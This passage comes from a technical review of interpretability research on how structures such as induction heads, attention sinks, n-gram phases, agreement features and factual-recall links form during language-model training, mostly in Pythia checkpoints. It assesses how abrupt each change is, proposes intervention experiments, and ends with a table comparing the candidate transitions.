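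Most of these boundaries are far from when the induction heads form. In the 14M model, the first boundary comes about 8 billion tokens after step 1,000. Only the 160M model has a boundary within one checkpoint of step 1,000, and no model has one within a checkpoint of step 512. The 160M boundary falls at step 2,000 in every seed, but warm-up also ends around then.

The spacing of the boundaries suggests that the HMM is mostly dividing up a slow drift. In the 14M model, each of the last four states lasts between 33,000 and 36,000 steps. The other sizes are less regular, but their later states are also long and broadly similar in length. Seeds agree very closely in most sizes, but the same drift in every run would also produce the same boundaries. Fitting the HMM to smoothed versions of the 14 curves would show how many boundaries remain without any abrupt change.

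The checkpoint schedule makes the HMM even less likely to place a boundary early in training. Only 11 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints come before step 1,000, and the HMM ignores the number of steps between checkpoints, so late checkpoints dominate both the rescaling and the fit. Fitting the HMM only to the first few thousand steps of a run with frequent checkpoints would be a better way to look for induction heads.

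How the statistics are rescaled also matters. Van der Wal and colleagues write that they standardised them across seeds at each checkpoint. Taken literally, this would subtract the average trajectory and erase any transition that all seeds go through at the same time. The consistent boundaries suggest that they rescaled over the whole run, as Hu and colleagues did, but this is worth checking before reusing the method.

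The HMM is better at finding runs that go wrong. In the 410M model, stable runs pass through the states in order, while the two unstable ones enter a state early and later return to previous states. But the states reliably predict a run's final performance only with data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

#### The same states in a different order of data

If the states reflected particular structures, changing the order of the training text might change the states. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, retrained models with Pythia's architecture on the same text in four orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the text by how early people typically learn its words, by word frequency, or by the variety of its verbs. Sorting also changed the kinds of text used at each stage of training. For example, sorting by word frequency put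 more computer code near the beginning.

They fitted a single five-state HMM to all the orders and found the same sequence of states in each, differing mainly in how long the models stayed in each state. We would expect this if the states track general progress, such as the growth of the weights, but it is also compatible with the same structures forming in the same order whatever the text. Measuring prefix matching in these runs could distinguish the two explanations if changing the order of the text shifted when induction heads formed.

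More direct evidence suggests that simple weight statistics are poor indicators of induction. Xu compared the singular values of each head's output weights with its induction selectivity and found only weak correlations, none stronger than 0.29. A statistic averaged over every layer would presumably be even less sensitive to a change in a few heads.

### A phase diagram for the residual stream

Song and colleagues found a much sharper change in Pythia-1.4B, close to the date for induction heads. They analysed the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Their input is 96 long documents, a third each from books, scientific papers and government reports. At every layer they calculate two numbers for each document:

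*u* = |δ|² / √(tr *C*²)  and  *d*<sub>C</sub> = (tr *C*)² / tr *C*².

Here δ is the difference between the document's average vector and the average over all the other documents, *C* is the covariance matrix of the vectors within the document, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *u* is high when the document is easy to tell apart from the others, and *d*<sub>C</sub> is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary. For example, if the tokens vary in two directions with variances of 3 and 1, then tr *C* is 4, tr *C*² is 10 and *d*<sub>C</sub> is 1.6. If |δ|² is 3, *u* is 0.95.

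Each layer becomes a point in a diagram with *u* on one axis and *d*<sub>C</sub> on the other, and a document traces a path from the first layer to the last. In eight trained models from other families, the paths quickly entered a small central region and stayed there. In 156 runs with random weights, most paths drifted away from it. Song and colleagues call this region the working phase and use it as a detector. A checkpoint is in the working phase if more than half the points from the deeper half of its layers lie in the region.

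They applied this rule to 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The share of points in the working phase jumped from almost zero at step 256 to a large majority at step 512. In the same interval, a second quantity, which measures how far the movement between two layers continues in the same direction at the next layer, fell from about 0.54 to roughly zero. The two results are not fully independent, because the researchers calculated both from the same paths.

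#### A match with step 512

This interval ends at step 512, the target for a detector of induction-head onset. It also contains step 391, the onset according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. Of the activation and weight statistics on Pythia, this one matches the onset's timing best.

A single boundary placed at random among the 19 checkpoints would fall within one checkpoint of the target 16% of the time, and the chance is higher for a detector that tends to respond early in training. UAS rises just before the jump, between steps 128 and 256, while most of the rise in prefix matching comes after step 512, when the jump is over. In the public checkpoints, the jump therefore falls between the two reference transitions, but there is no evidence there that links it to either.

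A direct link is also doubtful because of what the two numbers measure. Documents become easier to tell apart when each token's vector carries information about the topic or style of the surrounding text. Heads that average over many earlier tokens could supply that information without copying, whereas an induction head fetches one specific token. The jump may therefore mark when the model starts to use its context in a general way, which could be a precondition for induction heads or just another result of early training.

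The rule also misclassifies the untrained model, placing 89% of the points in the working phase at step 0. Song and colleagues exclude this checkpoint because its paths are still drifting in a constant direction and only happen to be passing through the region. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means position in the diagram isn't enough, and a fully automatic detector would also need the second quantity. The evidence also comes from one run, though the measurement would be easy to repeat on PolyPythias.

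### Runs that would separate the explanations

Testing whether the jump in Pythia-1.4B is connected to induction heads requires runs in which one changes without the other. The HAPAX model of Şahin and colleagues is a good candidate because its only strong induction head formed gradually. If the residual-stream geometry jumped at the same step in HAPAX, the ordinary model and the control with random tokens left out, induction heads could not explain the jump. If the jump were missing only in HAPAX, the case for a connection would be much stronger. The same comparison would work for the PR and activation similarity.

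Chen and colleagues shifted the rise in BERT's UAS by suppressing syntactic attention for different lengths of time. If intrinsic dimension responds to syntactic attention, its dip should shift with UAS. A dip that stayed at the same step would suggest that intrinsic dimension responds to some other change in the model.

Changing the warm-up length would test the remaining explanation for Pythia. Induction heads take less than 1% of a full run to form, so someone could retrain just the first few thousand steps of a small model with several warm-up lengths and save frequent checkpoints. If a statistic shifted with the end of warm-up but prefix matching did not, the statistic would be responding to the learning rate. If both shifted, the result would be inconclusive, because a slower warm-up can also delay the heads.

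## Other transitions in language models whose mechanisms are not yet verified

Induction heads and syntactic attention are only two transitions, and both come early in training. Someone who tunes a detector on both has nothing left to test it on, so more reference cases would be valuable.

A new case should meet three conditions. First, the change must recur in runs with different seeds, and the checkpoints must place it within a narrow range of training steps. Second, researchers must be able to measure the structure without using the behaviour it is supposed to explain, as they can with the prefix-matching score and UAS. Third, an intervention during training must change the structure and the behaviour together; ablating a finished model isn't enough.

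Even the existing cases do not fully meet the last condition, because the smeared-key experiment used only models with one or two layers and the syntactic regulariser also penalised attention to nearby words. The five candidates below fall further short, each for a different reason.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks, the heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text, probably exist because attention weights must sum to one. When no token is relevant to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and putting it on the first token has little effect if that token's value vector adds little to the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's values are unusually small and its key points in a similar direction to the queries of later tokens.

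Xu counts a head as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times its attention to other positions. The table gives the share of heads that count as sinks.

| Tokens (billions) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.9% | – | – |
| 20–23 | 29.7% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 80 | 46.1% | – | – |
| 104–117 | – | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 | – | 70.3% | – |
| End of training | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

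Xu contrasts a sharp transition in OLMo 1B with gradual ramps in the other two models. He describes the OLMo checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens (steps 56,000 and 126,000) as adjacent, but this is true only in his sample, and the public series has 69 checkpoints between them. The main rise could have taken anywhere from 2 billion tokens to nearly all of the 147 billion between the two checkpoints.

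The contrast also depends on the axis, because OLMo's jump stands out only when the tokens are plotted on a logarithmic scale. Its share rose by 54 percentage points per doubling of the tokens, compared with 16 for OLMoE and 11 for Pythia. Per billion tokens, OLMo's share rose by 0.43 points during its jump, while OLMoE's rose by 0.46 between 20 and 104 billion tokens and Pythia's by 1.3 between 6 and 21 billion. Counting heads above a threshold can also exaggerate abruptness. If attention to the first token grows slowly but at a similar rate in many heads, they will all pass the threshold at about the same time.

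There is still some reason to suspect that the sinks in OLMo had a sudden common cause. At 117 billion tokens, they were all in layers 3 to 5 (counting from 0), and by 264 billion every layer from 2 to 15 had some. If an early layer began to mark the first token in a way that later layers could detect, heads in all those layers could start using the mark at once. Gu and colleagues describe a possible mark in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's vector becomes extremely long after the first few layers. However, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports training runs with different optimisation settings in which the size of these extreme values varied largely independently of the share of sinks, so a mark may matter even if its size has little effect.

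Attention sinks appear at different times in different models. Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters on batches of a million tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or about 1 to 2 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times earlier than in OLMo 1B. Their definition of a sink was different, requiring a head to put an average of more than 30% of its attention on the first token of a 64-token text, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Warm-up lasted only 100 steps, so it can't have triggered the change directly. Lower learning rates delayed the sinks and made them less common.

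#### A structure without a known ability

Researchers can prevent sinks from forming. Gu and colleagues replaced the usual attention formula with one whose weights don't have to sum to one, and no sinks appeared in models with up to a billion parameters. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) trained models with the Pythia-410M architecture, with and without a gate on each head's output. The gate multiplies every number in the output by a learned factor between 0 and 1, so a head can contribute almost nothing without using a sink. The gate kept attention to the first token low throughout training. At the end, this attention averaged 1.3% with the gate and 8.4% without it.

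These are good interventions on the structure, but it is unclear what behaviour should change with it. When Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the next token from each layer, the two models had comparable losses. Neither study links sinks to an ability the model gains when they form. The gate is also imprecise. It reduced the training signal reaching the first token's value vector from 25 times the average for other tokens to about 6 times, so it may change what the model learns in other ways.

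The mechanism probably also differs between architectures. Gu and colleagues gave models a text made of one repeated token. The sinks vanished in LLaMA and Mistral models, which encode only relative positions and therefore compute the same vector for every copy. In GPT2-XL, which has a learned vector for each position, 62% of heads still had sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It identifies a circuit in GPT-2, and each component of that circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks.

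Sinks could still be useful for testing whether a detector finds a structural change, and the gated runs, where sinks don't form, could be used to check for false positives. The first step would be to measure average attention to the first token at the 69 unused OLMo checkpoints. OLMo 1B has only one run, so comparing seeds would require PolyPythias. In Pythia 1B, no head was a sink at step 512 and 14 were by step 3,000, so steps 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 10,000 are the natural checkpoints to measure. To look for a behaviour that changes with the sinks, one could train gated and ungated models from the same seed and check whether their losses on any group of tokens diverge just as the sinks form.

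### N-gram phases

An n-gram model predicts a word from the *n* − 1 words before it, using only counts from a text collection. A unigram model uses how often each word occurs, and a bigram model uses how often each word follows the previous one. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* compares n-gram models with more than 1,400 checkpoints of neural language models, using words in sentences that did not occur in the training data. The neural models' log probabilities correlate most strongly with unigram probabilities early in training, then with bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-gram probabilities.

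The same pattern appears in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, in GPT-2 models trained on a different text collection, and in Mamba and RWKV, two architectures without standard attention. Michaelov and colleagues trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models, with six seeds each, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities of any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher.

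This is strong evidence that the pattern repeats, but weak evidence that the changes are abrupt. If a model's predictions moved smoothly from bigrams to trigrams, its correlation with each would still rise and fall in turn, with the peaks in the same order. Finding the checkpoint where a correlation peaks doesn't show that anything special happened there. The number of phases also depends on which values of *n* one tests.

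The results for Mamba and RWKV also show that attention heads aren't necessary for the phases in general, though each architecture may reach the same predictions in its own way. In a transformer, a unigram prediction needs no information about the text, and a bigram prediction needs only the current token, which MLPs can process without any attention head. A trigram prediction also needs the previous token, so some head must bring that information to the current position, though it need not be a specialised previous-token head. In the small model of Hoogland and colleagues, predictions of common three- and four-token sequences improved before such heads formed, perhaps because diffuse attention to nearby tokens was enough.

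Michaelov and colleagues point to bigram circuits that Chang and Bergen identified in the Pythia models, and to neurons in OPT models that respond to specific n-grams. A bigram circuit is a plausible structure for the second phase. But if one finds the circuit by searching for the smallest part of the network that reproduces bigram predictions, the behaviour defines the structure, so the dates measured for the two will agree even if the circuit has nothing special about it. A better measure would start from the weights, for example by calculating how strongly the path through the MLPs links each token to its usual successors.

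One could remove the need to learn bigrams by adding the log probabilities of a fixed bigram model to the network's logits from the first training step. The network would then only have to learn to improve on the bigram model's predictions. If the bigram phase depends on a circuit the network has to build, that circuit should not form, and the network's own logits should never resemble those of a bigram model. The experiment could also test whether the later phases come sooner. The Parc-Pythia runs would be a good baseline because they last only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and have 73 checkpoints for each of six seeds. The new runs could use the same seeds and save at the same steps.

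### Subject–verb agreement

After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Bayazit and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's agreement accuracy rises between about steps 64 and 2,000. That interval is only 1.3% of training, but the number of tokens the model has seen grows more than thirtyfold over it. The interval may therefore contain several smaller changes, one for each kind of agreement.

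Another behavioural measure suggests an equally long rise. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of pairs such as "I love books." and "I love book." at 27 checkpoints of Pythia models. The preference for the correct form began to grow by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion, when the correct form was roughly 30 to 35 times as probable. Their tests also cover verb tense and pronouns, so these token counts aren't specific to agreement. But the measure is continuous, and it grows over at least a tenfold increase in tokens.

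#### Following features with a crosscoder

Bayazit and colleagues mainly wanted to know what the model represents as it learns agreement. A common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A feature often has a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun". But autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint learn separate dictionaries, so feature 10 at one checkpoint has no connection with feature 10 at another.

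A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For a token with activation vector *x*<sub>c</sub> at checkpoint *c*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(Σ<sub>c</sub> E<sub>c</sub>*x*<sub>c</sub> + *b*)  and  *x̂*<sub>c</sub> = D<sub>c</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>c</sub>.

The list *f* gives the strength of every feature and is the same for all checkpoints. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. Each checkpoint has its own matrices E<sub>c</sub> and D<sub>c</sub>, so a feature can point in a different direction at each one, or have no effect at some. The training loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions *x̂*<sub>c</sub> and the use of many features. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features, each on 400 million tokens of text.

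To measure what a feature does, they estimate how much log P(wrong verb) − log P(correct verb) would increase if its strength were zero. This is the feature's indirect effect (IE). They then compare the checkpoints with a score called RELIE:

RELIE<sub>c</sub> = |IE<sub>c</sub>| / Σ<sub>k</sub> |IE<sub>k</sub>|.

If removing a feature changes the preference by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 at the first, second and third checkpoints, those are its scores. The next table lists some of the features found in Pythia-1B.

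| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| The word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model seems to rely on particular word pieces early in training and on more general categories later. The preposition feature would make sense for sentences like the one about the keys, where a phrase separates the verb from its subject. These are selected examples, though, and people interpreted the features by reading the texts that activate each one most.

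RELIE has limitations for dating a change. It gives only relative effects, so a feature with effects of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.008 gets the same scores as one with effects a hundred times larger. It also can't show when a feature appeared between two of the three checkpoints. And because the feature strengths are computed from all three checkpoints together, the method may attribute to an early checkpoint a distinction that only the later ones make clearly.

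The features also do not meet the condition of an independently measured structure, because Bayazit and colleagues chose them by their effect on agreement. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia first handles agreement with a diffuse collection of neurons, which suggests that there may be no compact structure at this stage whose formation could be dated.

A simpler structure to track is the model's representation of whether the subject is singular or plural. A probe at the position just before the verb could show when this representation forms in all ten PolyPythias seeds, using the checkpoints at steps 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000. One could then repeat the first 2,000 steps of training while removing the probe's direction from the model's activation vectors, refitting the probe often in case the model stores the information elsewhere. A control run should remove a random direction of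 similar importance. If only subject-verb agreement got worse, that would be strong evidence that the representation plays a causal role.

### The output layer

A probe may detect the subject's number well before agreement accuracy rises, because the model also has to learn to use that information to predict the verb. The model's last step multiplies its final vector *h* by the output matrix, which has one row *w* for each token in the vocabulary, so a token's logit is *h* · *w*. Suppose *h* is (1, 2) and the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (0.5, −0.5). The logit for "are" is then 0.5 lower than the logit for "is". If later training changes the difference between the rows to (−0.5, 0.5), the same *h* makes the logit for "are" 0.5 higher.

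*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a delay in Pythia-6.9B. On simple agreement sentences, a probe of the final vectors was almost perfect by step 512, while the model's own choices were still at chance. Replacing the output matrix with one from any other intermediate checkpoint didn't help, so the vectors also have to change before the output matrix can use the information.

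To find when the matrix changes most, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its rows instead of to activations, so they needed only the saved weights and no text. They combined six measures of change between checkpoints into a score that is high only when all six are high. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600. Around the same time, the rows came to reflect the meanings of words. In Pythia-160M, probes could pick out all 35 categories tested, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000.

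Their significance test is a good model for other detectors. They shifted each of the six measures in time by a random amount, which preserves each measure's shape but removes any agreement with the others, and checked how often the shifted measures scored as high as the originals. The probability was 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the probability was 0.12, so the peak could easily be due to chance.

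The dating is still imprecise. Pythia has no public checkpoint at step 1,600, so the window has to extend to step 2,000. Simpler measures of how far the rows move, which don't use a crosscoder, show the largest change at step 256 or 512. The learning-rate warm-up also ends inside the window, at step 1,430 according to He and colleagues. The evidence comes from one run of each size, so it doesn't show how much the window varies between seeds.

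#### Changing the speed of the output layer

He and colleagues also trained models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, changing only the learning rate of the output matrix.

| Learning rate of the output matrix | Median step at which its features peaked |
|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 128 |
| Normal | 64 |
| Four times normal | 32 |

A probe could detect how common the next token was from the model's vectors before the model's predictions reflected it. When the output matrix learned faster, the predictions caught up sooner. Halving the warm-up left the peak unchanged, which is evidence against warm-up as the cause. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats, so the intervention mostly affected timing.

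Of the candidates in ordinary text, this one comes closest to meeting the condition on interventions. But each setting was run only once, and the twofold shifts are exactly one step on the checkpoint grid. The date that moved is the median peak of individual features, at step 128 or earlier, which is different from the window found in the larger models, which begins at step 512. He and colleagues also note that changing the learning rate affects the vectors as well as the output matrix.

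The result means that part of any delay between structure and behaviour in the two reference transitions could come from the output layer, because the behavioural measures depend on that layer and the structural measures bypass it. This is most plausible for induction heads in Pythia, which form in the same window. He and colleagues tested only autoregressive models, so it is unclear whether anything similar contributes to the delay in BERT.

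A direct test would be to slow the output matrix's training during the first 2,000 steps of a small Pythia model, save frequent checkpoints, and measure both prefix matching and the in-context learning score. If the heads formed on time but in-context learning improved later, the delay would be due to the output layer. Fitting the crosscoder to PolyPythias checkpoints, including steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000, would show whether the window recurs across seeds.

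### Factual recall

The best training intervention among these candidates comes from an artificial task. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, which the text states in varied sentences. To separate knowledge from memorised wording, the researchers tested the model on new sentences about people it had seen in training.

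They measured the loss on the tokens that give an attribute's value. A model that predicted each value according to its overall frequency, without using any information about individuals, would have a loss equal to the entropy of the values. With 200 equally common employers, for example, this would be ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. The model's loss quickly reached this level and plateaued there before the model began to learn about individuals. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people, and the curves agreed well across five seeds.

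Earlier research on trained models suggested looking for a structure in which an early attention head gathers the parts of the name at its last token, MLPs retrieve the facts stored for that name, and a later head brings the relevant fact to the position where the model uses it. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention from the attribute's position to the name increased throughout the plateau. They argue that until this attention develops, errors in predicting an attribute produce little useful training signal at the name, so the model can't store the fact efficiently.

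They tested this with a method they call attention patching. They trained a reference model, saved copies of it at several steps, and then trained a new model from scratch. For every text, the new model used the attention weights of one saved copy instead of its own. Weights from later in the plateau made learning faster, and weights from after it removed the plateau. Weights from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. Attention to names was unusually low at those steps because the model was still learning which values are common for each type of attribute.

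This pattern is hard to explain if the plateau only reflects how many biographies of each person the model was trained on. The new models were trained on the same kind of text at the same rate, and only their attention differed. However, patching replaces all the attention weights at once, so it doesn't isolate the head that links attributes to names. Attention weights taken after the plateau might also carry some of the reference model's knowledge of individuals, so weights from just before the plateau ends are a cleaner test. Zucchet and colleagues found the same three phases in recurrent networks, so a plateau doesn't require attention heads.

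It is also unclear whether ordinary pretraining has such a plateau. The researchers found that the plateau became much shorter when some people appeared far more often than others, presumably because the model forms the link on the common names and can then use it for the rest. Names in web text vary enormously in frequency, so the link may form early, with the model learning each fact later, at a time that depends on how often the fact occurs. The average loss on facts would then fall smoothly, as in the example of the fifty abilities.

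Researchers could look for the link in Pythia by choosing facts about names that are very common, moderately common or rare in its training text. At every public checkpoint up to step 20,000, and in all the PolyPythias seeds, they would measure the loss on each answer and the attention from the answer's position to the name. If attention rose abruptly at the same step for all three groups, but the loss improved first on the common names, the result would be consistent with a shared link. Researchers could then test whether the rise in attention causes the drop in loss by patching attention between checkpoints from before and after the rise in a small Pythia model. They would have to patch only the heads that attend to names, because patching every head would also supply induction heads and syntactic attention.

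### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Repeated and narrowly dated | Structure measured independently | Training intervention | Checkpoints to examine next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks | No; the sharp case is one OLMo 1B run | Yes, from attention | Prevents sinks, but no known ability moves with them | OLMo 1B, steps 56,000–126,000; PolyPythias, 512–10,000 |
| N-gram phases | Repeated very closely, but gradual | Not yet | None | Parc-Pythia, retrained for 4,000 steps |
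| Subject–verb agreement | Wide bracket, steps 64–2,000 | Partly; selected by effect on the task | None | PolyPythias, steps 64–2,000 |
| Output layer | Three Pythia sizes, one run each | Yes, from weights | Moves both, in single runs of a 31M model | PolyPythias, steps 256–2,000 |
| Factual recall | Five seeds, artificial text only | Yes, from attention to names | Removes the plateau, in artificial text | Pythia and PolyPythias, up to step 20,000 |
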